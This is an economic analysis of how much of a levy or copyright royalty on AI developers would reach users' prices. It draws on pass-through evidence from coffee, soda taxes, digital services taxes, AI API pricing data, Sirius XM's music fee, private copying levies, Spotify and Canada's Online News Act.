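Coffee prices follow costs slowly. Leibtag, Nakamura and colleagues found in *Cost Pass-Through in the U.S. Coffee Industry* (2007) that a 10-cent increase in the cost of a pound of green beans raised manufacturer and retail prices by 2 cents in the same quarter. If the increase lasted for several quarters, manufacturers eventually passed on about the whole 10 cents. Data from the first quarter alone would therefore give the false impression that coffee companies absorb 80% of a cost increase.

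Other figures for coffee look much lower because they compare percentage changes. Leibtag and colleagues found that a 10% rise in bean prices led to a rise of about 3% in retail prices. If beans account for 30 cents of a $1 price, a 10% rise adds 3 cents, and a company that raises its price to $1.03 has passed on the full increase. Uribe's *Discussion of ‘Accounting for Incomplete Pass-Through’* gives a long-run figure of 0.26, which also compares percentage changes, so it doesn't mean that coffee companies absorb three quarters of the cost.

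Nakamura and Zerom (2009), in *Accounting for Incomplete Pass-Through*, explain why the figure is so low. Their benchmark is a company that always charges the same multiple of its costs. Compared with that benchmark, local costs cut pass-through by 59%, because beans are only part of what it costs to sell coffee. Companies also accept a smaller percentage markup when beans become more expensive, which cuts the remaining pass-through by 33%. This leaves about 27%, close to Uribe's figure.

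Changing a price costs companies only 0.23% of revenue. That hardly affects how much of their costs they eventually pass on, but it is enough to explain why they wait. Almost all of the delay occurs at the wholesale level rather than in shops.

The smaller markup is the most useful finding here for AI, because it means that coffee companies don't quite charge a constant multiple of their costs. A company that did would pass a revenue royalty on in full, since the royalty would raise its effective marginal cost by a percentage and its price would rise by the same percentage.

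### A tax that shoppers could avoid

When some sellers escape a charge, buyers can switch to them, as happened with Philadelphia's tax on sweetened drinks. Seiler, Tuchman and Yao (2020), in *The Impact of Soda Taxes*, found that sales of taxed drinks in the city fell by 46%. More than half of the lost sales moved to stores outside Philadelphia, so the net fall was only 22%. Shoppers who drove to the suburbs avoided the tax but spent time and petrol doing it, a loss that isn't reflected in any price.

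City stores absorbed little of the tax, even though absorbing more might have helped them keep those shoppers. From data on several thousand drinks in stores in and around the city, Seiler and colleagues estimate that 97% of the tax reached shoppers and that prices rose by 34%.

The size of the tax probably explains this. A shop that makes a few cents on a bottle can't absorb a tax worth about a third of the price, even if it loses half its customers by passing the tax on. An AI developer with a wide margin could absorb a 1.5% levy to keep its customers. But it would be in the same position as a Philadelphia shop if the royalty were half of its sales, as in Peukert's calibration.

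### What a surcharge on the bill can't tell us

Digital services taxes are the closest existing charge to a levy on AI revenue. Several countries make large online platforms pay a percentage of the revenue they earn from local users, wherever the company is based. Britain has charged 2% since April 2020, and France introduced a 3% tax in 2019.

The platforms announced price increases in response to the taxes. In November 2020, Google began adding a 2% surcharge to bills for advertisements shown in Britain. In 2021 it added 2% in France, where the tax was 3%. Amazon raised the fees it charges marketplace sellers by 3% in France and later by 2% in Britain. Critics of these taxes often cite the announcements as proof that customers pay them.

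When a company adds a surcharge, the total price may change by a different amount. Google sells much of its advertising by auction. Suppose an advertiser will pay at most £1.00 for a click. If Google adds a 2% surcharge to cover a tax, she can lower her bid to 98 pence and still pay about £1.00 in total. If all her rivals do the same and the number of advertising slots stays fixed, the total price of a click doesn't change. Google then bears the tax, even though every customer sees a surcharge on the bill.

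Amazon sets its own fees, so its announcement is more informative. A British seller who used to pay Amazon £3.00 on a £20 sale would pay £3.06 after a 2% increase, and the extra 6 pence covers the tax. But Amazon could have been planning to raise its fees anyway, or it could spend more on attracting sellers in other ways. The sellers must also decide whether to charge shoppers £20.06, and some compete with goods Amazon sells directly, which aren't subject to the British tax.

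Before France adopted its tax, the consultancy Deloitte and its French law firm Taj forecast that consumers would bear 55% of it, businesses that use the platforms 40%, and the large internet companies about 5%. This was a prediction, so it doesn't show whether the surcharges raised total prices. To measure that, researchers would have to compare what customers paid in total, before and after the tax, with what similar customers paid in countries without one.

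An AI developer could also add a "European levy" line to its bills. If it then gave large customers bigger discounts, or postponed a planned price increase, the line would overstate how much of the levy its customers were paying.

### How many rivals AI developers have

Most public data on AI sales come from OpenRouter, a marketplace where programmers can buy access to nearly every model through one account. *Substitution Across LLM API Products in the OpenRouter Market* (Lisk, 2026) reports that five developers handled 87% of the tokens in its data from August 2025 to February 2026: Google, xAI, Anthropic, OpenAI and the Chinese developer DeepSeek.

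Revenue is more concentrated than use. Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, count only three developers with more than 5% of paid revenue on OpenRouter in the last quarter of their main data, which end in May 2026. In their calculations for that quarter, they use three equal developers with 27% of the market each and assign the remaining 19% to free, small and unidentified models. With straight-line demand and constant marginal cost, three equal developers would pass on 75% of a per-unit fee.

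These shares cover only usage through OpenRouter, whose customers are mostly people who build applications and want to be able to switch models. The data leave out ChatGPT and other consumer apps, as well as large companies that negotiate their own contracts.

Buyers may also have fewer options for a particular task than the overall market shares suggest. Demirer and colleagues find that sales in programming, health and marketing are about as concentrated as they would be if two or three equal-sized firms made all of them. In the Microsoft data they studied, more than half of business customers used only one model in a given month. Most of those that used several did more than 90% of their work with one.

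Economists disagree about how directly developers compete. New models rarely draw users from other developers' models, according to MIT FutureTech's *What Model Releases Do and Don’t Tell Us*, which summarises work by Andrey Fradkin and his co-authors. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, most of its users seemed to come from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But Zhang and colleagues find that newer models from rivals take about four fifths of the market share that a leading model loses in its first year.

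The findings may differ mostly because the studies cover different lengths of time. Fradkin and his co-authors looked at the 20 days before and after each release, while Zhang and colleagues followed models for a year and found that half of buyers' eventual switching takes about five and a half weeks. A levy would last for years, so the slower switching matters more for who pays it. Zhang and colleagues also show that a developer's own new models take a larger share, about a third, if customers prefer to stay with the same developer.

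### Falling prices that rarely change

ChatGPT's main paid plan launched at $20 a month in 2023, and $20 is still a standard price for a chatbot subscription. Token prices also rarely change once a model is on sale. Zhang and colleagues find that developers of closed models change them in fewer than 5% of months.

Prices fall because new models replace old ones. The price per token for a given level of capability drops by 71% a year, according to Zhang and colleagues. The average price buyers pay drops by only 17% a year, because many of them move to better models instead of saving the money.

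A developer is therefore most likely to pass on a levy when it launches its next model. At a decline of 71% a year, a 1.5% levy passed on in full would delay the fall in prices by four or five days, so customers might never notice that the model cost slightly more than it would have without the levy.

Some price changes in 2026 were much larger than any levy under discussion. On 30 July OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna, a model for routine high-volume work, by 80%, and the price of the stronger GPT-5.6 Terra by 20% (AWS, *Amazon Bedrock announces up to 80% lower prices for OpenAI GPT‑5.6 models*, 2026). Three weeks later it cut GPT-5.6 Sol to a promotional price of $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens, available until at least 21 November (AWS, *Amazon Bedrock announces reduced pricing for OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol*, 2026).

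OpenAI reports in *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* that one set of software improvements helped cut the cost of serving a model by 20%. A saving of that size makes its 80% price cut hard to explain by lower costs alone, so OpenAI was probably also trying to win customers.

Developers can reverse such discounts later. The programmer Simon Willison reports that Google scheduled the prices of its Gemini 4 Carbon and Argon models to double on 1 December. Zhang and colleagues describe two earlier cases, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Flash, in which the developer raised a low launch price after many customers had adopted the model. If a 1.5% levy started in the same month as such an increase, researchers could learn almost nothing about the levy's effect by comparing prices before and after.

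### How buyers respond to price

Demirer and colleagues estimate that a 10% price rise cuts use by about 11%, based on data from companies that host the same open-weight model. When one host raises its price, a buyer can get the identical model from another, so total use would fall by less if every host raised its price.

Lisk estimates how use responds to price for groups of models, such as all of Google's cheaper ones. A 10% price rise cuts use by about 8% in his preferred calculation, and by 11% if he assumes that less AI use takes place outside OpenRouter. Zhang and colleagues get about 7% by comparing different models, and almost 9% from cases where a developer changed the price of a model already on sale. The second estimate has a wide uncertainty range, roughly 4 to 15%.

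Estimates that a 10% price rise would reduce use by less than 10% are puzzling. If a developer could raise its price by 10% and lose only 7% of its sales, it would take in more money while serving fewer tokens, so it should keep raising the price until customers become more sensitive to it. Developers may be holding prices down to grow, or the estimates may be too low because expensive models have advantages missing from the data. Zhang and colleagues also estimate the fall in use from developers' profit margins, assuming that prices are already at their most profitable level, and get 14 to 19%.

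Customers also differ widely in how they respond to price. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, describes overall demand as inelastic, meaning that use changes by a smaller percentage than price. But businesses will pay a lot for tasks they depend on, while hobbyists move quickly to cheaper models. A levy would probably lead hobbyists to use less AI and businesses to pay more for about the same amount.

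The most price-sensitive customers responded quickly to a recent promotion. The marketplace OpenRouter reports in *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox* that daily use of two discounted models, GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna, rose to 5.6 and 13.8 times their earlier levels. Use of Sol, which had no discount, rose by 11%. Total use of Terra and Luna was even higher after the discounts ended, but OpenRouter attributes this mostly to a few very large users.

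This promotion is a poor guide to what a levy would do. The discount made two models cheaper than their rivals, which gave customers a reason to switch. A levy on every developer would raise all their prices together, so customers could avoid it only by using less AI or finding an exempt model.

None of these studies measures how customers' sensitivity to price varies as the price rises, which matters more for pass-through than their average sensitivity does. Lisk assumes, as do Zhang and colleagues, that customers respond to percentage rather than dollar changes in price, which makes a developer's best price close to a fixed multiple of its costs. Zhang and colleagues use a median gross margin of 73%, so each dollar of sales costs about 27 cents to serve, and the price is about 3.7 times the cost. Each added dollar of cost would then raise the price by about $3.70, and users would pay all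 of a royalty charged on revenue.

That result comes from the shape of demand that the two studies assumed. Neither observed developers responding to a cost increase. Coffee companies reduced their percentage markups when costs rose, and AI developers may do the same.

### Cheaper models that might be exempt

Closed models cost about six times as much as open ones on average but handle nearly 80% of the tokens on OpenRouter, according to an MIT Sloan article on research by Frank Nagle. He and his co-author estimate that customers worldwide could save about $25 billion a year by switching to open models where it made sense. If most customers don't switch over a price difference that large, they seem unlikely to switch over a 1.5% levy on closed models alone.

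Lisk estimates that when a closed model becomes 10% more expensive, use of the average competing closed model rises by about 1.3%, while use of the average open model rises by less than 0.1%. A closed developer would therefore worry much more about whether its closed rivals had to pay for training data than about whether open models were exempt.

Lisk's data end in February 2026, so these findings may already be out of date. In May, Chinese open-weight models handled more than 60% of OpenRouter's traffic, up from about 1% in 2024, according to PixelMind's *Chinese Models Now Run 60% of OpenRouter Traffic* (2026), which summarises a CNBC report. According to the same article, Ali Ghodsi, chief executive of the software company Databricks, said that businesses now use cheap open models by default and pay for Claude or GPT only when they have to.

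Token counts overstate the commercial importance of open models. If open models handled 60% of tokens at a sixth of the price of closed models, they would earn only 20% of the revenue. But the buyers of these tokens care most about price, and an exemption would give them another reason to avoid closed models.

Price increases would vary among customers. In a model by the Toulouse School of Economics, people who get little value from AI choose the cheap open model, and those who get a lot stay with the premium one. The premium developer lowers its prices for customers in between, who might otherwise leave. If open models were exempt from the levy, these in-between customers would probably see the smallest price increases, and the developer would recover more of the levy from the customers who value its model most.

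### How much of each fee would reach prices

The next table gives rough ranges for the share of a fee that would end up in users' prices after a year or two, once developers had replaced most of the models on sale today. The ranges are judgements based on the studies above and on simple models of competition.

| Fee | If every seller pays | If only one developer pays |
|---|---|---|
| Per-unit fee | 70 to 110% | 20 to 50% |
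| Revenue royalty | 20 to 50% | 5 to 25% |
| Lump-sum fee | about zero at first | about zero at first |

For a per-unit fee that every seller pays, the low end of the pass-through range comes from the six manufacturing industries. The high end allows for prices to rise by slightly more than the fee, as in cement. The estimates for coffee and Philadelphia's drinks tax both fall inside this range.

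The pass-through range for a royalty is the range for a per-unit cost multiplied by marginal cost as a share of the price. That share is 27% at the median margin used by Zhang and colleagues, and at most about half judging by Anthropic's accounts. A 1.5% royalty on a $20 subscription is 30 cents. The price would rise by 6 to 15 cents, and the developer would bear the rest.

The royalty range's weak point is its assumption that developers pass on about as many cents per dollar of added cost as cement and coffee companies do, although AI margins seem much wider. If developers instead keep their prices at a fixed multiple of cost, as the demand studies imply, users would pay the full 30 cents.

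The right-hand column matters most for a law that charges developers for training in one country. That column's per-unit range starts at 20%, the rate in the earlier example where only one of four identical developers pays. If customers had no close substitute for that developer's model, the rate would be nearer 50%.

A levy on sales in Europe belongs in the left-hand column, because American and Chinese developers would owe it too. Exemptions would move it partway towards the right-hand column. Philadelphia's experience suggests that sellers who paid a very large royalty could pass on almost all of it even if some competitors escaped it, because they wouldn't have enough profit to absorb it.

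It is harder to estimate a range for a lump-sum fee because the fee affects how many models developers release before it affects prices. Training costs are sunk once a model exists (*Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, 2026), but developers have little time to recover them. Zhang and colleagues find that a leading model's share of revenue falls by half within 12 weeks of its launch period and by 96% within a year.

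They calculate that, with a 60% margin, a model pays for itself only if its annualized revenue a month after launch is about 2.6 to 3.1 times what it cost to develop. A licence fee of $100 million for each new model would require another $260 million to $310 million in annualized revenue at that point. Some of this burden is spread across later models, which reuse earlier research, but a developer might still release new models less often.

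Users could lose more from slower releases than from higher prices. If every developer released its models a month later, buyers at any given time would pay about 11% more for the same capability than without the delay. That is about seven times the effect of a 1.5% levy passed on in full.

Researchers would learn most by measuring how much developers raise prices on new models when a cost rises for every developer. A European levy would let them do this by comparing what European and American customers pay for the same model, which costs about the same to serve in both places. They would have to include surcharges, discounts and usage limits. If European prices rose by a third of the levy, developers would be accepting smaller markups. If prices rose by the full levy, Peukert would be right about pass-through.

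Researchers could try a version of this now with the cost of renting chips, which affects every company that hosts open-weight models. Demirer and colleagues find that prices for open-weight models change about three times as often as prices for closed models, which gives researchers more price changes to study. But hosts selling identical models have thin margins and probably pass on more of their costs than OpenAI or Anthropic would.

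## What earlier compulsory licences and levies did

Several older laws make companies pay for creative work, rather than for inputs like the fuel and beans that cement and coffee companies buy. In response, some companies raised their prices, some closed, one changed what counted as music revenue, and one stopped carrying the works.

| Law | Who paid | Who received the money | What the fee depends on | Could the payer do without the works? |
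|---|---|---|---|---|
| US satellite radio licence | Sirius XM | Record labels and performers | Revenue | No, except on talk channels |
| Private copying levies | Makers and importers of devices | Creators, publishers and producers, and some cultural funds | Usually each device or blank disc | It doesn't use them, but its customers may |
| US webcasting licence | Internet radio stations | Record labels and performers | Each song played to each listener | No |
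| French streaming tax | Music streaming services | A public body that funds music | Revenue | No |
| US licence for songs | Music streaming services | Songwriters and music publishers | Mostly revenue | No |
| Canadian news law | Google, but not Meta | News organisations | A negotiated sum | Meta could |

Most companies that pay for works under compulsory licences use them every day. A radio station that loses its licence has to stop playing songs, but an AI developer can go on selling a model long after it has finished copying the books. Unlike a single payment for the training copies, a levy on AI revenue would still work much like a radio royalty, because the developer would owe it for as long as it sold the model.

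### Sirius XM's music fee

Sirius XM, the only satellite radio service in the United States, plays recordings under a statutory licence. The Copyright Royalty Board, a panel of judges at the Library of Congress, sets the rate. The Board's *Determination of Rates and Terms for Preexisting Subscription Services* (2013) set it at 9% of revenue in 2013, rising in steps to 11% in 2017. The law at the time required the judges to seek, among other things, a fair return for copyright owners, a fair income for the company and as little disruption to the industry as possible.

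In December 2017 the board raised the rate to 15.5%, starting in 2018. SoundExchange, which collects the royalty, had asked for at least 23%, while Sirius XM wanted a rate near the lower end of a range from 8.1% to 11%, according to Fox Business' *Sirius XM Satellite Radio to Pay Higher Royalty Rate Starting in 2018* (2017).

Sirius XM charges subscribers a "U.S. Music Royalty Fee" on plans with music channels. According to a customer notice published by RAIN News, this fee rose from 13.9% to 19.1% of the plan's price on 15 February 2018, two months after the board's decision.

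On a plan with a base price of $15, the fee went up by 78 cents. If the royalty applied to the whole bill, Sirius XM owed 89 cents more, so the higher fee covered about 88% of the extra royalty. But as with Google's surcharge on advertising, the total price may have changed by a different amount than the fee.

Suppose Sirius XM had planned to raise the base price to $15.50 that spring but dropped the plan because the fee was going up. Subscribers would then have paid only 21 cents more than they would have without the new royalty, even though the fee on their bills rose by 78 cents. Discounts can create a similarly large gap between the change in the fee and the change in what subscribers pay. If another 10% of subscribers got $5 off, the average payment would fall by at least 50 cents while the fee stayed at 19.1%.

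### When the fee falls and the bill rises

In its most recent price change, on 24 February 2026, Sirius XM cut the fee on satellite plans from 21.4% to 19.98% and raised the standard prices of most plans. The company told customers that their promotional rates would not change.

The next table uses the fees Sirius XM lists for March 2025 and February 2026. Dividing each fee by its percentage rate gives the base price, and adding the fee to the base price gives the approximate total.

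| Plan | Fee before | Fee after | Total before | Total after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Music & Entertainment (satellite) | $4.40 | $4.33 | $25 | $26 |
| Music Plan (satellite) | $2.14 | $2.00 | $12.10 | $12.00 |
| Streaming Platinum | $0.81 | $0.97 | $10 | $12 |

On the Music & Entertainment plan, the fee fell by 7 cents but the total rose by about a dollar. On the cheaper Music Plan, the base price barely changed, so subscribers benefited from the lower fee. The price of the streaming plan rose by about $2, although the fee on streaming plans has been 8.8% since 2018.

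Sirius XM's plans without music are a useful comparison because they carry no music fee. The News, Sports & Talk plan went from about $13 to $14 a month in 2023, the same increase as on most satellite music plans, according to The Desk (2023). Its standard price went up again in 2026. Sirius XM evidently had reasons other than music royalties to raise prices.

The royalty rate for recordings has been 15.5% since 2018, but the fee still rose from 19.1% to 21.4% before the recent cut. The fee also covers songwriters' royalties, according to Sirius XM's *U.S. Music Royalty Fee*, and these may partly explain the change.

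An earlier Sirius XM price increase looks even less like a simple pass-through. The Desk's *SiriusXM to increase subscriber rates over music royalty fee* (2014) reported that most packages would cost nearly a dollar more from January 2015. The royalty for recordings rose that month from 9.5% to 10% of revenue, which added 10 cents on a $20 bill. Sirius XM may have been catching up with earlier royalty increases, but the music fee gave it a convenient explanation for raising prices by much more than that month's royalty increase.

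### What the expert and the subscribers argued

In 2012 Thomas Lys, an accounting professor at Northwestern University, testified for SoundExchange before the royalty board. According to SoundExchange's summary, he said Sirius XM had passed earlier royalty increases on to subscribers, through its prices or the music fee, and intended to do so again. SoundExchange used this to argue that a royalty rising from 12% to 20% wouldn't disrupt the company's business, though Sirius XM's witnesses said higher royalties might.

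SoundExchange wanted the judges to believe that customers would pay, because this made a high royalty look harmless to Sirius XM. In the AI debate, by contrast, technology companies usually say that customers would pay, and rightsholders usually say that the companies would. Lys had seen Sirius XM's internal forecasts, so his evidence deserves some weight. But he was trying to show that the company could afford the royalty, and the summary gives no estimate of what its prices would have been without one.

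In *Kirkpatrick v. Sirius XM Radio Inc* (2024), a proposed class action, four Oregon subscribers accuse the company of leaving the fee out of its advertised prices. They calculate that the fee brought in $1.36 billion in 2023, more than the company's net profit of $1.26 billion.

The $1.36 billion figure is 21.4% of subscriber revenue. If that revenue already included the fee, the fee was 21.4/121.4 of it, or about $1.1 billion. Comparing the fee with Sirius XM's profit doesn't help show who bears the royalty either. If the company renamed a fifth of every bill a "satellite fee", that fee would also roughly equal its profit.

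A judge refused to dismiss the case in October 2025. The claim that the fee brought in more than the company paid in music royalties is still an allegation, because a judge at that stage generally accepts the plaintiffs' factual claims for the sake of argument. Radio World's *SiriusXM Bid to Drop Class Action Lawsuit Over Hidden Fees Fails* presents the claim as a court finding.

The lawsuit suggests one way a separate fee could increase pass-through. On a $23.99 plan, the fee added $5.13, according to Complete Music Update's *SiriusXM breaches consumer rights by charging an extra music royalties extra fee* (2024). A customer who chooses a plan by its advertised price may not notice when that fee goes up, so raising it loses the company fewer subscribers than raising the base price would. Sirius XM now includes the fee in its advertised prices, which it says is to comply with a new California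 law. AI developers could have the same advantage if the law let them leave a levy out of their advertised prices.

The plaintiffs also complain that rivals such as Spotify and Apple Music charge no separate royalty fee. Those companies pay royalties too, but include the cost in their prices.

### What the shareholders lost

Investors expected the 2017 decision to hurt Sirius XM. Its shares closed down 5.3% at $5.36, according to Hypebot's *Sirius XM [SIRI] Stock Falls On News Of 40% Royalty Rate Increase*. The company had about 4.5 billion shares, so its owners lost roughly $1.35 billion. The new rate added about $225 million a year in royalties on revenue of $5 billion, or $1.1 billion over the five years it was supposed to last.

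The fall in the share price is good evidence that the royalty cost shareholders something, but it can't show that they bore the whole cost, or how much subscribers paid through the higher music fee. A company with no direct competitor, like the single AI developer in the earlier example, can lose about the full amount of a fee even when its customers also pay more. Investors may also have expected part of the increase before the decision, or worried that the rate would stay high after 2022.

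### How close Sirius XM is to an AI developer

Sirius XM's royalty is a good precedent for a statutory licence with a revenue royalty, because the company pays a percentage of its revenue every year and the owners of the recordings can't refuse to license them. Some of its competitors are exempt, as some open-source AI models might be. FM stations pay songwriters but not labels or performers, and anyone with a car radio can listen to them for free. Sirius XM still raised the fee it charges subscribers, perhaps because they had already chosen to pay rather than listen to FM.

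One difference is that 15.5% is about ten times the levy Mistral has suggested. Sirius XM also depends heavily on music. One of SoundExchange's experts used Sirius XM's own survey to estimate that the music was worth between $5.75 and $10.37 a month to the average subscriber. Even so, the company found ways to save money, such as signing direct licences with small independent labels at lower rates. An AI developer that paid for each work would have more room to do this, since most books are easier to replace than hit songs.

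A better test may come when the Copyright Royalty Board sets the rates for 2028 to 2032. It has opened a proceeding to do so, according to its *Determination of Rates and Terms for Satellite Radio and "Preexisting" Subscription Services*. If the rate changes, researchers could compare how much the prices subscribers pay after discounts change for music plans and for News, Sports & Talk. If music plans went up by 50 cents more than the talk plan, that difference would be a much better estimate of pass-through than the size of the music fee.

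### Levies on printers, music players and phones

Many countries let people copy works for private use and compensate rightsholders through a levy on devices and blank discs. The manufacturer or importer usually pays it. In *Private Copying and Fair Compensation*, Kretschmer (2011) compared levies, VAT and retail prices for printers, the iPod Touch and tablets in 20 countries. He found that sellers don't always pass the levy on to consumers. Printer makers seemed to absorb it, while Apple seemed able to pass it on.

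His own tables make the finding about printers less certain. They list the lowest online prices he found in April 2011 for two HP models in five of the countries.

| Country | Officejet price | Officejet levy | LaserJet price | LaserJet levy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | €68 | €12.00 | €174 | €40.00 |
| Austria | €68 | €3.67 | €173 | €36.85 |
| Belgium | €89 | €4.70 | €131 | €56.54 |
| United Kingdom | €68 | none | €144 | none |
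| France | €73 | none | €135 | none |

The Officejet's prices support his conclusion. German and British shoppers paid the same €68, although the German price included a €12 levy. After VAT and the levy, sellers kept about €47 in Germany and €57 in Britain.

The result was different for the more expensive LaserJet, which cost about €140 on average in the eight EU countries in his sample that had no levy on it. Germans and Austrians paid about €34 more, which is most of their levies. Belgians paid less than the no-levy average, even though their levy was the highest. Together, the two printers' prices don't show that manufacturers generally absorb levies.

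The evidence on Apple has a different problem, which is that it combines the levy with VAT. Kretschmer found a correlation of 0.84 between the price of the 64-gigabyte iPod Touch and the total of levy and VAT, compared with 0.29 for the Officejet. But VAT is a percentage of the price, so if an iPod costs more in one country for any reason, the VAT on it is higher too. The price and the total would therefore tend to rise together even if Apple absorbed every levy.

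The levies were also small compared with other differences between countries. In Austria, for example, the VAT on the iPod was €58 and the levy was €8. In EU countries with no levy on it, the same iPod cost from €299 to €391, a gap almost five times the highest levy in the sample.

Kretschmer thinks who absorbs a levy depends partly on who sells the product. A large retail chain can refuse to pay the manufacturer more, so the manufacturer absorbs the levy. If many small shops compete for customers, they may have to absorb it themselves. Apple had more control over who sold the iPod and at what price. AI developers are more like Apple in this respect, because they mostly sell directly to customers.

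### Apple's price rise in Germany

A price change when a levy begins is better evidence than a comparison of countries. *German private copy deal results in Apple device price hike* (Cooke, 2016) reports that Apple raised its German prices by €6 for iPhones and €7 for iPads at the start of 2016, and told the Associated Press that a new levy agreement was the reason. The increase was about the size of the levy and came just after the industry agreed to pay it, so Apple probably passed on the full amount to buyers, at least at first.

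The agreement also covered payments going back to 2008 for smartphones and 2012 for tablets. Apple couldn't charge people who had already bought those devices, so its shareholders probably bore the back payments. An AI developer's shareholders would likewise bear a settlement over an old model.

A €6 levy is 1% of the price of a €600 phone, close to the levy rates Mistral has suggested for AI. But the German levy was a fixed amount per device, and companies usually pass on that kind of levy more fully than one set as a percentage of revenue.

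### What the estimates assume

Some estimates of how much of a levy consumers bear are assumptions. Oxera's *Is there a case for copyright levies?* (2011), which the phone maker Nokia commissioned, assumes that device makers pass on 75% of levies. It calculates that abolishing levies in the EU would benefit consumers by €375 million a year, through cheaper devices, and manufacturers by €166 million. Consumers get about 70% of the total largely because of the 75% assumption.

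Oxera's headline estimate of the gain to consumers is much higher, at €601 million to €1,088 million a year, because it also assumes that digital music sales would grow faster without levies. Songwriters would lose €70 million a year in levies and, depending on that growth, end up anywhere from €16 million worse off to €30 million better off.

Oxera's model predicts that only 0.02% of songwriters would stop writing if the levies disappeared, since levies are a small part of most songwriters' income. This prediction counts against Peukert's expectation that payments would bring in new work, because a levy that gives each creator a few euros is unlikely to persuade many people to write another song.

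Private copying levies raised €1.06 billion worldwide in 2024, most of it in Europe, according to *New Private Copying Global Study highlights the continued importance of private copying* (2026) from CISAC, which represents authors' collecting societies. CISAC's *Private Copying Global Study 2026* puts the cost to consumers at €1.14 to €3.19 per person a year, depending on how many devices a household uses. CISAC's summary also gives a range of €2 to €5.

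These figures show that a levy can raise a large total without costing any one household much, though they appear to count the whole levy as a cost to the buyer and so don't show how much of it manufacturers absorb. The amount each recipient gets can also be small. Kretschmer calculated that recording artists got less than one cent per album from levies. More than 20 countries reserve part of the money for social and cultural purposes, such as artists' pensions and music festivals.

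### Levies that outlive their products

Like an AI levy, a private copying levy is owed regardless of which works anyone copied. Its weakness is that it applies only to particular products. Levy revenue in the EU rose from €173 million in 2001 to €568 million in 2004, then fell to €415 million in 2009 as blank tapes and discs disappeared and companies fought levies on newer devices. Japan's levy still doesn't cover smartphones, and its revenue has fallen sharply. CISAC estimates that Japan could raise up to €213 million a year from a levy on phones, tablets and computers.

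A legislature could make the same mistake with AI by putting a levy on chatbot subscriptions. If people later got most of their AI through phones, cars or office software, creators would receive less even as AI use grew. According to Oxera, charging more for devices with more memory also gave manufacturers a reason to build phones with less memory. A fee per work would similarly encourage AI developers to use less data.

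### Small radio stations that closed

American internet radio stations also play recordings under a statutory licence, but the standard fee is a fixed amount for each song played to each listener. Until the end of 2015, small stations could pay a percentage of their revenue instead, typically 10% of the first $250,000. In 2016 the standard rate for free stations was 0.17 cents per song per listener.

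Suppose a free station plays 15 songs an hour to an average of 200 listeners and earns $50,000 a year from advertising. It used to owe $5,000, but at the standard rate it owes almost $45,000. It has no price to raise, and if it plays many more advertisements, its listeners can switch to a larger station.

Live365, which hosted thousands of small stations, shut down at the end of January 2016 after losing both its investors and the special rates, so the royalty wasn't the only cause. Many small stations had also stopped broadcasting in 2002, after the government set a fee per song. Congress responded that year with a law that let small stations negotiate to pay a share of their revenue.

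When a station closed, its owner lost a business, its listeners lost their programmes, and the labels and performers who were supposed to benefit got nothing from it. Large services such as Pandora also paid more, but they had subscribers and far more advertising to help cover it. A per-query fee could similarly force a free chatbot to close if it earns less from each query than the fee.

### Spotify's 13 cents

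France introduced a 1.2% tax on the French revenue of music streaming services in January 2024. The money goes to the Centre national de la musique, a public body that supports the music industry, so a songwriter doesn't automatically receive a share when people stream her songs. Later that year, Spotify raised its standard French subscription from €10.99 to €11.12 a month.

Without VAT, the increase was just under 11 cents, close to the tax of about 11 cents on each subscription. German subscribers were still paying €10.99 at the time. The comparison with Germany makes the French case more convincing than the Sirius XM fee and suggests that Spotify passed on nearly the whole tax.

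Among these cases, the French tax is the closest in size and form to Mistral's proposed levy. It also fits badly with the simple theory, which predicts that a company with a very low marginal cost will absorb most of a tax on revenue. Spotify can stream to another listener very cheaply, but it pays about two thirds of its revenue to rightsholders. If its contracts guarantee them a minimum amount for each subscriber, that minimum acts like a marginal cost.

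Spotify may also have had a political motive. It had campaigned against the tax, and an odd price like €11.12 reminded French subscribers of it. A company that wants to discourage other governments from copying a tax may pass on more of it than would maximise its profit. AI developers could do the same, so the first price change after a levy might overstate what users end up paying. Researchers would learn more by checking whether the price gap between countries lasted through the next few increases.

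### Music revenue that became audiobook revenue

In the United States, Spotify pays songwriters and music publishers for part of their rights under a blanket statutory licence, mostly as a percentage of revenue. It had added 15 hours of audiobooks a month to its Premium plan, and in March 2024 it began treating the plan as a bundle. Only part of the subscription then counted as music revenue, which reduced the payments.

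At the time, Premium cost $10.99 and Spotify sold audiobooks separately for $9.99. Dividing the $10.99 in proportion to those two prices leaves $5.76 for music. The legal formula is more complicated than this. *Billboard* estimated that songwriters and publishers would lose about $150 million in the first year.

Spotify didn't lower its price for subscribers when its royalty fell. In July 2024 it raised Premium to $11.99. It might have charged even more if it had still owed the full royalty, and it also had to pay for the audiobooks. Still, this gives users little reason to expect a cheaper subscription when a company finds a way to pay creators less.

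The collecting society that administers the licence sued Spotify. A federal judge dismissed the case in January 2025 but later allowed the society to revise its claims. SoundExchange sued Sirius XM for $150 million in unpaid royalties, but the court ruled in August 2025 that the Copyright Act doesn't authorise SoundExchange to bring such a suit, according to Bloomberg Law's *Sirius Beats SoundExchange's $150 Million Music Royalty Suit* (2025). A law that charges AI developers a share of revenue would need to set clear rules for bundles and give the collecting body the power to sue.

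### Meta stops carrying Canadian news

Canada's Online News Act, passed in 2023, requires the largest online platforms that make news available, including through links, to pay news organisations. Google agreed to pay C$100 million a year, adjusted for inflation. The money is for Canadian news organisations, mostly in proportion to how many journalists they employ, with limits on the share broadcasters can receive.

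Rather than pay, Meta began blocking news on Facebook and Instagram in Canada in August 2023. A year later, the Media Ecosystem Observatory, a Canadian research group, estimated that the country's news outlets had lost 85% of their engagement on the two platforms. Publishers got no money from Meta under the law and lost readers, and users who had followed the news on Facebook had to look elsewhere.

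Meta could drop news because people mostly use Facebook and Instagram for other things. A search engine without news would be much less useful, which helps explain why Google paid. The same difference could matter for AI. A company that sells a coding agent could easily do without Canadian newspapers, but one whose chatbot answers questions about current events could not.

The Canadian case is most relevant to chatbots that retrieve recent articles, since a developer can turn that feature off in one country. It can't easily remove articles from a model it has already trained, but it can leave them out of the next one. If a law required a separate payment for the work of a small country's publishers, they would be especially at risk of being dropped, because the developer might lose few customers by doing so.

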